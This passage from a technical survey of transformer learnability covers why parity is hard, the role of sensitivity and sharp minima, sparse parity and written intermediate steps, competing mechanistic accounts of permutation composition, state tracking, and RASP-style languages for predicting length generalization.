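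For even $n$, the final number has a size of only $2\tanh(c)/n^2$, where $c$ sets how strongly the two heads favour their positions. With $c=1$ and $n=6$ it is about 0.04, which gives the right answer a probability of only 51%. Layer normalization, a standard operation that divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries, can amplify this number as much as necessary. Chiang and Cholak's network was perfectly accurate when they tested it on strings of up to 1,000 bits.

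They then trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same position information, but these never learned parity, nor did those trained with many other settings. Part of the difficulty is that the weight the first head uses to compute $k/n$ has to be exactly 1. With 500 ones in the string, raising the weight by 0.2% moves the mark from position 500 to position 501, which reverses the answer. As this weight varies, the loss goes up and down so rapidly that the gradient is little help in finding the right value.

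Other constructions depend less on special position information. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, use three layers and a position encoding that contains no information about the string's length. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) gives a four-layer construction without layer normalization and proves that one layer is not enough if the MLP has a fixed size. Hsu (2026) points out in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* that one layer suffices if the MLP may grow with the string. More heads also help, but slowly. According to *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026), one layer with $k$ heads can compute the parity of $k$ bits but not of $k+1$.

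Neural networks can therefore express parity, and quite compactly with at least two layers. Parity also has a short program in RASP, but it can't be expressed in the stricter variant C-RASP.

### Sensitivity and sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, showed that the fragility isn't specific to one construction. Their argument uses average sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit flips that change a function's output, averaged over all inputs:

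$$\text{as}_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x} \left|\{\,i : f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\,\}\right|,$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is the string $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. For five bits, parity has a sensitivity of 5, since every flip turns an even count into an odd one or the reverse. Majority, which is 1 if most of the bits are ones, is much less sensitive. A flip can change the majority only if the string has two or three ones. This is true of 20 of the 32 strings, and in each of them exactly three flips work. The average is $20\times3/32 = 1.875$. For longer strings the gap widens, because parity's sensitivity is $n$ while majority's grows like $\sqrt n$.

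High sensitivity is difficult for attention because attention takes averages. In an average over $n$ positions, flipping one bit changes the result by about $1/n$, so a network whose answer depends on every bit has to magnify very small differences. It can do this with large weights, or with layer normalization when the standard deviation is small. Hahn and Rofin prove that for parity, the weights, the magnification from layer normalization, or both have to keep growing as the strings get longer.

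Strong magnification also makes the network vulnerable to small changes in its weights. To measure this, they define sharpness as the average squared change in the output when the weights $\theta$ move a distance $\rho$ in a random direction $\Delta$:

$$L_{\rho,n}(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\|\Delta\|=\rho}\left(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-T_\theta(x)\right)^2.$$

For a transformer $T$ whose two possible outputs are 1 and −1, their theorem is

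$$\lim_{\rho\to0}\,\liminf_{n\to\infty} L_{\rho,n}(T) \;\ge\; \liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{\text{as}_n(T)}{n} - \epsilon.$$

(The lower limit, lim inf, is the limit of the smallest values that keep occurring as $n$ grows, and $\epsilon$ shrinks exponentially with the transformer's width.) For parity the fraction is 1. A squared change of 1 is as bad as replacing the network with one that always outputs 0, halfway between the two answers. For majority the fraction goes to zero and the theorem gives no useful bound. The order of the limits matters because it means that parity breaks down on long enough strings, however small the error in the weights. This helps explain why transformers that have learned parity on short strings fail on longer ones.

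Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers to compute parity, majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each function and length. Sharpness increased steadily with length for parity. For the other functions, it was orders of magnitude lower and barely increased. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness shot up as the loss suddenly fell.

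Those successes show that training can sometimes reach a sharp minimum. The theorem describes the loss surface near a solution rather than the path that training takes to it, and it applies to very long strings. A more favorable loss surface does not guarantee learning either. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies parity in tensor networks, another type of trainable model, and proves that no bad local minima obstruct learning there. Training may still get stuck halfway, even though a downhill path to the solution exists. Sharpness is good evidence that parity is fragile in transformers, but it probably does not fully explain why gradient descent fails to find it.

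### The preference for low sensitivity

If sensitive functions are hard for transformers, training should favour less sensitive ones when more than one function fits the data. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022), Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a string one symbol at a time and update a stored state. With weights drawn at random from a wide range, transformers mostly computed functions of very low sensitivity, while LSTMs computed more sensitive ones. The researchers then trained both on 1,000 random strings of 40 bits with random labels. Both fitted the labels perfectly, but the transformers learned less sensitive functions.

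Hahn and Rofin connected this preference to sharpness. They trained transformers on part of the input-output tables of random functions of 10 bits and used them to fill in the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the original ones, and new transformers trained on the completed functions had flatter minima.

This preference has limits. Bhattamishra and colleagues did not find the same difference between transformers and LSTMs when they trained them to classify the sentiment of real text. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that the preference makes transformers fail to learn some functions when the input bits contain random errors.

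Average sensitivity may not be quite the right measure, either. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, a randomly initialized transformer almost surely has some string on which flipping a single bit never changes its output. The function that returns the first bit has no such string, although its average sensitivity is only 1. The paper therefore predicts that transformers effectively cannot learn this function, whereas Hahn and Rofin list it among the functions transformers learn well.

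String length probably accounts for much of this disagreement. When Chiang and Cholak trained transformers to return the first bit of 10-bit strings, the networks did hardly better than guessing on 1,000-bit strings. The first position receives a smaller share of the attention as strings get longer. Multiplying the attention scores by $\log n$, where $n$ is the string length, solved the problem, so a small change in architecture can make a function much more natural for a network to learn.

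### Sparse parity

In a sparse parity, the label depends on only $k$ of the $n$ bits, and the learner isn't given their positions. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers failed on the parity of all 40 bits but learned the parity of 4 unknown bits out of 40. LSTMs learned the full parity easily, but on the sparse version they memorized the 30,000 training examples and stayed close to chance on new ones.

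A sparse parity has a sensitivity of only $k$, however long the string is, and a transformer can compute it by attending to the relevant positions. The difficulty is finding them. There are 91,390 ways to choose 4 bits out of 40, and 24 random examples would rule out every wrong choice with a probability above 99%. The data therefore contains enough information, but a learner that improves its guess step by step gets almost no indication of which changes would help.

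If the bits are written as 1 and −1, the parity of a set $S$ is the product $\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i\in S} x_i$. If a guess $S'$ differs from $S$, then $\chi_S(x)\chi_{S'}(x)$ is the product of the bits that belong to only one of the two sets, which averages to zero. A guess with three of the four bits right therefore agrees with the labels exactly half the time, just like a guess with none right. Barak, Edelman and colleagues explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) that any method that learns only from slightly noisy averages over the data needs on the order of $n^k$ such averages. Gradient descent is one of these methods, since a gradient is an average over examples.

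Other methods can avoid this limit. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination quickly finds the relevant bits if all the labels are correct. Elimination fails if some labels are wrong. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) notes that the best known algorithm then takes nearly exponential time if $k$ grows in proportion to $n$. The limit also assumes that the input bits are uniformly random. According to *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025), unbalanced inputs can reveal which bits are relevant, so that even a one-layer transformer can learn the task.

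Barak and colleagues also found the weak signal that lets gradient descent succeed. A ReLU neuron whose weights are all 1 is active when most of the bits are 1, so its activity follows the majority. The gradient for weight $i$ depends on how strongly the majority correlates with the label times $x_i$. If bit $i$ is relevant, multiplying by $x_i$ cancels it from the label, which leaves a parity of $k-1$ bits. Otherwise the product is a parity of $k+1$ bits, and the majority correlates less with larger parities. With two relevant bits out of five, the magnitude of the correlation is 0.375 for relevant bits and 0.125 for irrelevant ones.

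This difference shrinks like $n^{-(k-1)/2}$. The random error in an average over $m$ examples is about $1/\sqrt m$, so detecting the difference takes roughly $n^{k-1}$ examples. For $k=4$, doubling the length of the string multiplies the number of examples needed by about eight.

In experiments with up to 30 bits and $k\le4$, MLPs, transformers and several other networks all learned sparse parities in $n^{O(k)}$ steps, with the exponent growing in proportion to $k$. The loss usually stayed flat for a long time and then dropped abruptly. In a million runs, none succeeded unusually early, as some would have if training were a random search. Barak and colleagues found that, as with modular addition, there was steady progress before the sudden improvement. The largest change in any weight since the start of training grew gradually while the loss and accuracy were still flat.

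Learning can progress steadily and still be too slow. The exponent got worse for longer strings, and Bhattamishra and colleagues couldn't get transformers to generalize well when 5 of 100 bits were relevant, a case with about 75 million possible sets of relevant bits.

### Writing out intermediate results

Both kinds of parity become much easier if the network writes out intermediate results. For full parity, these can be the parities after each bit, so that 10110 produces 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the last one is the answer. Each step is an XOR of the previous result and one new bit, so its sensitivity is 2 however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers to do this and found that sharpness remained low even for strings of about 300 bits. Written steps also keep a running state from moving into ever deeper layers, as Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) point out in *The Topological Trouble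 With Transformers*.

For sparse parity, the intermediate results can form a tree. With eight relevant bits, the network first writes the parities of four pairs, then combines these into two results and finally into one. If the training data include the intermediate results, gradient descent gets feedback on each pair separately. It then has to find each pair among the 780 possible pairs in a 40-bit string, instead of finding one set of eight among about 77 million. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) makes a similar point about a task with three relevant bits per answer, where revealing one intermediate bit leaves a parity of only two. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that transformers can learn sparse parity with intermediate steps, either through reinforcement learning or from worked examples.

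Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derived an upper bound on the error for full parity that grows linearly with the string's length if the transformer writes out running parities, and exponentially if it answers in a single pass. However, the bound applies to an idealized learner that keeps both the weights and the sharpness small, and a large upper bound doesn't prove that the actual error is large. Their experiments also suggest that learning to answer in a single pass is hard. With 20-bit inputs and no written steps, they could not get transformers to converge on functions that combined more than five bits at a time.

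Whether parity is natural for transformers therefore depends on the output format. An LSTM can store the running parity in its internal state, and a transformer can store it in the text it writes. The format used in training may matter even if the final network doesn't need it. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that transformers can learn sparse parity with written steps and then learn to do those steps internally. Starting with written steps can thus let a transformer learn a single-pass solution that is almost impossible to find directly.

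## Composing permutations

A permutation rearranges a fixed number of items, and composing two permutations means carrying out one and then the other. The order of the inputs matters, unlike in parity and modular addition. Swapping the first two places of the row ABC and then the last two gives BCA, while the same swaps in the opposite order give CAB.

Researchers have trained networks to compose two permutations, a task much like adding two numbers in modular addition, and to track the running product of a long sequence of permutations. Two teams studied the two-permutation task with the same architecture but reported different algorithms, so the task also tests how far we can trust reverse engineering.

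### Groups, cosets and matrices

A *group* is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into another element of the set. The operation must be associative, meaning $(xy)z = x(yz)$. One element, the identity, changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers from 0 to $p-1$ form a group under addition modulo $p$. The permutations of $n$ items form the group $S_n$, where $xy$ means "$x$, then $y$". $S_3$ has six elements and $S_5$ has 120.

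A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. In $S_3$, doing nothing and swapping the first two places form a subgroup, because combining them never produces any other permutation. These are the two permutations that leave the third item where it is. If we follow each of them with a swap of the last two places, we get a *coset*, the two permutations that move the third item to second place. In general, all the permutations that move item $i$ to place $j$ form a coset. $S_3$ has nine of these cosets, each with two permutations, and $S_5$ has 25, each with 24 permutations. These cosets are exact, unlike the approximate ones that McCracken and colleagues needed for prime moduli.

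A *representation* assigns a matrix $\rho(g)$ to every element $g$ so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements: $\rho(x)\rho(y) = \rho(xy)$. If the three places that $S_3$ permutes are the corners of an equilateral triangle, every permutation is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a $2\times2$ matrix can describe. A simpler representation is the sign, a single number that is 1 if the permutation consists of an even number of swaps and −1 if the number is odd. The trivial representation is 1 for every permutation.

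These three representations are irreducible, meaning that none splits into smaller independent ones. Together they have $1+1+4=6$ matrix entries, and any function on the six permutations is a weighted sum of those entries. Finding the weights is called taking the Fourier transform on the group. For modular addition, the matrix entries are the familiar waves.

| Permutation of three items | How many | Items left in place | Trace of the $2\times2$ matrix | Sign |
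|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Swap two places | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Move every item along one place | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and in this table it is always one less than the number of items the permutation leaves in place. The same rule holds for the "standard" representation of $S_5$, which uses $4\times4$ matrices. This rule matters a lot for the dispute.

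### Multiplying matrices or comparing cosets

Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that networks compose permutations by multiplying matrices. The embeddings turn $x$ and $y$ into $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$, the hidden layer computes $\rho(x)\rho(y)=\rho(xy)$, and the output layer gives each candidate $z$ the logit

$$\text{logit}(z) = \text{tr}\left(\rho(xy)\,\rho(z^{-1})\right) = \text{tr}\,\rho(xyz^{-1}).$$

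The trace is largest for the identity, so the best candidate is $z=xy$. The clock is a special case, because the matrix of a rotation by $\theta$ has trace $2\cos\theta$. The proposal is attractive because one algorithm would cover every finite group.

Chughtai and colleagues tested it on a network with separate embeddings for the two inputs and one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, trained on $S_5$. Of the six nontrivial irreducible representations, only the sign and the standard representation mattered for the logits. Their traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and removing the rest did not change the loss. The embedding matrices had rank 17 out of a possible 120, with 16 for the entries of the standard representation's $4\times4$ matrix and 1 for the sign. They could also read $\rho(xy)$ from the activity of the hidden neurons.

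*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used the same setup and found that individual neurons took only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets of some subgroup. It found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from the multiplication of signs.

In one of their examples, a neuron checks whether the product of two permutations of five items, $x$ and $y$, moves the first item to place 5. The permutation $x$ contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 when it moves the first item to place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, respectively. The permutation $y$ contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 when the item it moves to place 5 comes from place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, respectively. If $x$ moves the first item to place 2 and $y$ then moves the item in place 2 to place 5, the sum is $2-2=0$. The sum is zero exactly when the two places match, which is when the product is in the coset of permutations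 that move the first item to place 5.

ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Together, the two neurons compute an absolute value, which is zero inside the coset and positive outside it. A positive value is evidence against all 24 permutations in the coset. With 25 such tests, one for each pair of item and place, the network can eliminate every candidate except the right one.

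The two accounts agree about the sign. Each network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two neurons for it. These neurons work like the difference network for XOR, detecting whether one input is even and the other odd.

To see how common coset neurons were, Stander and colleagues divided each neuron's variation within cosets by its total variation, searching all 156 subgroups of $S_5$ for the best match. Across 128 networks for $S_5$ and 100 for $S_6$, over 99.2% of neurons had a ratio below 1, and most of these ratios were below one in a million. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks.

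### Why the same weights fit both accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found a circuit that explains both sets of observations. It uses a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation merely shuffle among themselves. For $S_3$, these are the three corners of the triangle. For the standard representation of $S_5$, they are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The circuit is

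$$\text{logit}(z) = -\sum_{b,\,b'} b^\top\rho(z)\,b'\;\text{ReLU}\left(b^\top\rho(x)\,a - a^\top\rho(y)\,b'\right),$$

where $b$ and $b'$ run over the vectors in the set and $a$ is a fixed direction. Each pair of vectors gets a neuron, so $S_3$ needs nine.

For three items, we can work this out by hand if we turn the triangle so that its corners, which stand for places 1, 2 and 3, have heights 0, 0.87 and −0.87 in the direction $a$. The neuron for item $i$ and place $j$ takes the height of the place to which $x$ moves item $i$, subtracts the height of the place from which $y$ moves an item to place $j$, and applies ReLU. Its output weight is −1 for candidates that move $i$ to $j$ and 0.5 for all others.

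Let $x$ swap the first two places and $y$ the last two. The nine neurons then have these values:

| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.87 | 1.73 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 0 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Item 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The right answer moves item 1 to place 3, item 2 to place 1 and item 3 to place 2. It is the only permutation for which all three of those neurons are inactive, so it receives no penalty and its logit is 1.73. The three candidates that move exactly one item to the correct place get 0.43, 0.43 and −0.87, and the two that move none to the correct place get −0.87 each.

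Averaged within these groups, the logits are 1.73, 0 and −0.87, which is 0.87 times the traces 2, 0 and −1. The circuit only compares places and never forms a matrix product as a separate step, but its logits correlate strongly with the traces. They must correlate because the trace measures how many items two permutations treat alike, which is also the number of these cosets they share.

The same reasoning weakens the evidence from the hidden layer. If the logits contain the traces, a weighted sum of the logits recovers the whole matrix $\rho(xy)$. Logits are weighted sums of neurons (plus a constant), so a researcher can recover $\rho(xy)$ from the neurons whichever method the network uses. The embeddings don't show which method it uses either. The input weights in the example measure the height of a moved corner, so they are combinations of matrix entries. They also take the same value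 for all permutations that move the corner to the same place.

### Tests that separate the accounts

A network that composed permutations by multiplying matrices would not need neurons that are constant on cosets. An arbitrary combination of the 16 entries of the standard representation could take a different value for each of the 120 permutations, whereas the neuron in Stander and colleagues' example takes only five values per input. This coset structure is the strongest evidence against a plain matrix algorithm.

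The output weights also follow cosets. Stander and colleagues report an average correlation of 81.4% between the output weights of neurons that concentrate on the same coset. The correlation was −0.2% for neurons that share only the type of subgroup, such as the subgroup that fixes item 1 and the subgroup that fixes item 2, although such neurons often use the same representation. The researchers also found that one subgroup with ten elements could produce neurons with different representations in different runs. Under the matrix account, these would be different circuits, although they behaved identically.

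They rely heavily on another experiment, in which they replaced ReLU with the absolute value after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the average loss fell from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$. The coset account predicts this, since pairs of neurons approximate the absolute value. But He and colleagues' modular addition networks passed the same test without any useful cosets. Wu and colleagues repeated all the interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not hold, with results in the same direction. The experiments could have refuted the coset account, but their results support it only modestly.

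Wu and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test. If an explanation captures how a network works, it should help prove that the network is accurate without trying every input. They wrote a program that builds an idealised network from the proposed explanation, measures how far the real network differs from it, and counts the inputs for which the difference is too small to change the answer. Across 100 networks trained on $S_5$, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them when it used their explanation. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. The program based on the coset explanation guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network.

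That zero is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems, because Wu and colleagues had to make choices when turning an informal explanation into a proof, and they admit that these may have been too pessimistic. Their own explanation also failed for about half the networks. In some of those, the direction $a$ varied between neurons that should have shared it, and these networks had larger weights and a higher loss, as if training had got stuck. In others, neurons for some pairs of vectors were missing.

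All the networks Wu and colleagues examined had neurons that were both constant on cosets and limited to one representation. The coset account is therefore right about what single neurons respond to, and the representation account is right about which functions they can use. Neither adequately explains how the neurons work together, and nobody has a complete explanation for many of these very small networks.

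### Which representations training selects

In He and colleagues' proof for finite groups, each neuron learns a single Fourier component, which is an irreducible representation $\rho$ (together with its complex conjugate, if different). For groups such as $S_5$, where $\rho$ can be a matrix larger than $1 \times 1$, the proof also shows that training reduces each of the neuron's three weight functions to the form $u^\top\rho(g)v$, which the theorem calls rank one. Training also aligns the vectors of the three functions so that the output weights match the product of the two inputs.

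Wu and colleagues' circuit has the same form, but its vectors must come from a special set, such as the corners of the triangle. The theorem allows any vectors, and with an arbitrary $v$ the function is not constant on cosets. So the proof explains the Fourier patterns that both camps agree on, but not the cosets. It also relies on squared activations and a small-output approximation of the loss, so the special vectors may well depend on ReLU.

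On $S_5$, networks learn the standard representation much more often than its product with the sign, although both use $4\times4$ matrices. Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest usable set of vectors has five members for the standard representation and ten for the other. A complete circuit therefore needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. Across the representations of $S_5$, how often networks learn each one tracks the size of this set rather than the size of the matrices. This is decent evidence that training tends to produce compact algorithms here.

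The results differ in other settings. He and colleagues found that more neurons learned representations with larger matrices, because random starting weights contain more of these representations. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) predict that networks with tiny starting weights learn small representations first. For one-hot inputs and real matrices of size $d\times d$, the score that determines which representation is learned next is proportional to $d^{-(k-1)/2}$, where $k$ is the number of elements to multiply. A representation with $d=1$ has twice the score of one with $d=4$ when there are two elements, and 512 times the score when there are ten.

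These results don't directly contradict each other, since one concerns how many neurons end up with a representation and the other concerns which representation appears first. But they make it hard to predict which representations a particular network will learn. *A Toy Model of Universality* had already found that the choice, number and order of learned representations varied between runs, which supports weak universality but not strong universality.

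### Three ways to track a running product

To compose a long sequence of permutations, the network has to perform *state tracking*, which means working out the current state of something that changes with every input. People do this when they follow who holds which object in a story or what values the variables take in a program.

The obvious algorithm updates the state one permutation at a time, which would take a transformer about a hundred layers for a hundred permutations.

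Associativity allows a faster method. Because the brackets in a product can go anywhere, a network can multiply neighbours at the same time, then multiply the results, and so on. Let $s$ swap the first two places, let $t$ swap the last two, and let $r$ move every item one place to the right, with the last going to the front. The sequence $s, t, r, s, r, r, s, t$ takes three rounds. Each entry below shows what that part of the sequence does to the row ABC:

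| | Result for each block |
|---|---|
| Input | BAC, ACB, CAB, BAC, CAB, CAB, BAC, ACB |
| Round 1 | BCA, ACB, BCA, BCA |
| Round 2 | BAC, CAB |
| Round 3 | CBA |

Composing the permutations one at a time also gives CBA, after seven compositions. The tree uses seven compositions too, but it does many of them in parallel, so a hundred permutations would take only seven rounds.

A transformer that must output the state after every permutation can use a variant called an *associative scan*. In each layer, every position combines its block of permutations with the block just before it, so the blocks grow to length 2, then 4, then 8. By the third layer, position 6 has the product of permutations 1 to 6, and position 8 has the product of 1 to 8. Mozer and colleagues note that proofs about such logarithmic depth show that the solution exists, but not that training can find it.

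A shortcut can compose permutations of three items in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. Every permutation of three items consists of moves $r$ and swaps $s$, and a swap reverses the direction of any $r$ that follows it ($sr = r^{-1}s$). We can therefore push all the swaps to the end if we count each $r$ as $+1$ when an even number of swaps came before it and as $-1$ otherwise.

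Since $t = rs$, the example becomes $s, r, s, r, s, r, r, s, r, s$. The five moves count as $-1, +1, -1, -1, +1$ and add up to $-1$. The number of swaps, five, is odd, so one swap remains. Moving everything one place to the left turns ABC into BCA, and swapping the first two places gives CBA again. The only operations are parity and a sum modulo 3, and neither has to be computed step by step.

Bingbin Liu and colleagues generalised both ideas in 2022 to *semiautomata*, systems that move between a finite number of states according to their inputs. Unlike permutations, semiautomata can have irreversible steps such as resets. According to Marchetti and colleagues' summary, transformers whose depth grows logarithmically with sequence length can simulate all semiautomata. A fixed depth is enough for solvable semiautomata, but those constructions need more width.

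### Why five items are harder than three

A group is *solvable* if we can take it apart in stages that each involve only operations whose order doesn't matter. We can test this with commutators, which are products of the form $x\,y\,x^{-1}y^{-1}$. If the order of $x$ and $y$ doesn't matter, their commutator cancels to the identity.

In $S_3$, every commutator is either the identity or a cyclic shift of the three items by one place. These shifts commute with each other, so their commutators are all the identity and the process ends. $S_4$ takes one more stage. In $S_5$, the commutators generate all 60 even permutations, and the commutators of those generate the same 60 again, so the process never ends. $S_5$ is the smallest $S_n$ for which this happens.

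This makes it possible to compute with $S_5$. A commutator works like an AND gate because it equals the identity whenever $x$ or $y$ does. With five items, one can choose $x$ and $y$ so that they and their commutator all have the same cycle type, which allows the commutator to be an input to the next gate. David Barrington used this in 1986 to turn logical formulas into long products of permutations.

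Complexity theory describes the difference in terms of circuits, with a separate circuit for each input length $n$ whose size may grow only polynomially with $n$:

- $\text{TC}^0$ contains the problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth. Gates may have any number of inputs and may check whether at least a certain number of them are 1.
- $\text{NC}^1$ contains the problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows like $\log n$, where each gate has at most two inputs.

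Every problem in $\text{TC}^0$ is also in $\text{NC}^1$. Tracking three items is in $\text{TC}^0$ because parity and counting modulo 3 are both in $\text{TC}^0$. Tracking five items is complete for $\text{NC}^1$, so every problem in that class reduces to it, including simulating finite automata and evaluating logical expressions.

Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, transformers of fixed depth can solve only problems in $\text{TC}^0$. If $\text{TC}^0$ and $\text{NC}^1$ differ, as most researchers believe but nobody has proved, no such transformer can track five items through permutation sequences of every length. A transformer can still track them through up to 100 permutations, since combining these in pairs takes only about seven rounds.

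### What trained transformers do

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) generated a million sequences of 100 permutations for each of $S_3$ and $S_5$. They trained transformers on 90% of the sequences to output the state after every permutation, and used the rest for analysis. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on text, but others used larger Pythia models, GPT-2 models or models with random starting weights.

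They then compared the trained models with four possible algorithms. In their patching test, they changed the first permutation, which usually changes the final state. At a chosen layer, they restored the original internal values from the start of the sequence up to some position, and checked whether the original answer returned. They also trained linear probes to read the state and its parity at each layer. The algorithms predict different results:

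| Algorithm | Stretch that patching has to restore | Where probes can read the state |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | Grows by one position per layer | At a depth proportional to the position |
| Fixed-depth shortcut | Everything, after a fixed layer | At a fixed layer for all positions |
| Associative | Doubles with each layer | Twice as many positions with each layer |
| Parity, then associative | Doubles for everything except parity | Parity at a fixed layer, the full state as in the associative algorithm |

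The trained models matched one of the last two rows. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step updating or of the complete shortcut, even on $S_3$, where the shortcut exists. They note that a model running one of these algorithms must show its signature, but a model that shows the signature might still be doing something else.

In the associative models, parity and state accuracy improved together during training. The other models first learned the parity of the state for the full training length, then learned the rest of the state. They had attention heads that attended to odd permutations, and they predicted parity accurately on longer sequences than they did the full state. The associative models tended to converge faster, reach a lower loss and work on longer sequences.

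These transformers start with parity, even though transformers learn the parity of a long bit string poorly. The difference is probably the training signal. These models get feedback after every permutation, so they can begin learning parity from the first few answers, which depend on only a handful of swaps.

In the $S_3$ models that used parity, the six states formed a triangular prism in the internal values. One axis gave the parity, and the other two separated the states into three clusters, each with one even and one odd permutation. Any such pairing of the six permutations is a set of cosets, so these models had split the group into cosets, as the small networks for pairs did. This similarity is not very surprising in a group with only six elements. Li and colleagues suspect that the method for combining the non-parity parts is brittle and may rely on heuristics or memorization.

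Changing only the order of the training data sometimes switched a model from one algorithm to the other. Architecture and starting weights mattered more than size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, whether or not they had prior training on text. Pythia models tended towards the associative algorithm if they had prior training and towards parity if they did not.

Li and colleagues could also steer which of the two algorithms that both fit the task a model learned, by training it on a different task first. Training on parity first made models learn the parity method, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have become associative. Randomly initialised models always became associative if they first learned to predict the next token in artificial documents built from four "topics", each with its own mix of permutations. Documents of uniformly random permutations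 had no such effect. It isn't clear why the topics help.

### How architecture changes the solution

Marchetti and colleagues ask what happens in architectures other than transformers. Their two-layer networks receive all $k$ group elements at once, so they cannot combine them in stages. They have to multiply $k$ quantities using neurons that raise a sum to the $k$-th power. For $k=2$, this is possible because

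$$z_1z_2 = \tfrac14\left[(z_1+z_2)^2 - (z_1-z_2)^2\right].$$

For larger $k$, the corresponding formula uses every combination of plus and minus signs, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional input. For addition modulo $p$, this construction needs $(k+1)\,2^{k-1}\lfloor p/2\rfloor$ neurons. With $p=5$, that is 12 neurons for two numbers and 11,264 for ten. Marchetti and colleagues prove that exponential growth is unavoidable in general, so a more efficient construction wouldn't remove it. In 2,205 training runs, the width networks needed for a near-perfect fit followed the formula for the neuron count, though somewhat narrower networks often found good partial solutions.

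A recurrent network can reuse one small circuit that composes two elements at every step, so the width it needs depends on the size of the group but not on the length of the sequence. The step-by-step algorithm is therefore a compact solution for a recurrent network, as running parity was for an LSTM, even though it fits badly into a transformer. A deep feedforward network can arrange copies of the same circuit in a tree with $\log_2 k$ layers.

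For these two architectures, Marchetti and colleagues constructed the weights by hand and did not prove that training finds them. They have partial evidence from recurrent networks trained on modular addition of two numbers, where the matrix that updates the state came to mix only parts belonging to the same representation, as in their construction. For the tree, the better evidence comes from Li and colleagues' transformers, which learned something close to it without anyone building it in.

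## Short programs and longer inputs in transformers

Some of the transformers that Li and colleagues trained to track permutations also worked on sequences longer than any in their training data. This ability, called length generalization, is a demanding test of a learned algorithm. A network can fit every string of up to 50 symbols with rules that work only at those lengths. To handle 500 symbols, it needs a method that applies the same steps to inputs of any length, as an ordinary sorting program does.

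Several groups have therefore tried to predict length generalization using programming languages modeled on the transformer. They hypothesize that a transformer will generalize to longer inputs if a short program in such a language solves the task. This is one of the few proposals that could let us predict before training which algorithm a network will learn.

### RASP

Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced the RASP language in 2021. A RASP variable holds one value for every position of the input, and each line of a program acts on all positions at once. There are three main operations:

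- *Select* compares a key at each position with a query at each position. The result is a table of which positions each position reads from.
- *Aggregate* averages the values at the positions that the table selects.
- *Elementwise operations* apply a function to each position separately.

To find the majority bit in the string 10110, a program can select all positions, aggregate the bits to get an average of 3/5, and check whether the average is above 1/2. An attention head does the first two steps, and an MLP does the third. The same steps work for a string of any length.

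RASP is too permissive to predict what transformers learn, because it also has a short program for parity. The program multiplies the average of the bits by the length of the string to count the ones, then uses an elementwise operation to take the remainder after dividing by two. Transformers can express this program but rarely learn it.

In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed RASP-L, a restricted version of the RASP programming language, and conjectured that transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs when a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. Their reasoning is that many functions fit the short training inputs, and training is biased toward those that are simple for a transformer. If the simplest one works at every length, the network will also work on longer inputs. But if every general program is long, a rule that only holds for the training lengths may be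 simpler, and the network may learn that rule instead.

### Programs that count and compare

C-RASP, which Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024, makes the conjecture precise enough for proofs. A C-RASP program consists of statements that are true or false at each position. The simplest kind is true when the current symbol is a particular one, such as a 1. Programs can combine statements with "and", "or" and "not". They can also use the count $\#[\phi]$, which is the number of positions, up to and including the current one, at which the statement $\phi$ is true. A program may multiply counts by fixed whole numbers, add them up and compare the total with a constant. Its answer is the value of the final statement at the last position.

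The program for majority is a single comparison, which Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, use as an example with different letters:

$$\#[1] > \#[0].$$

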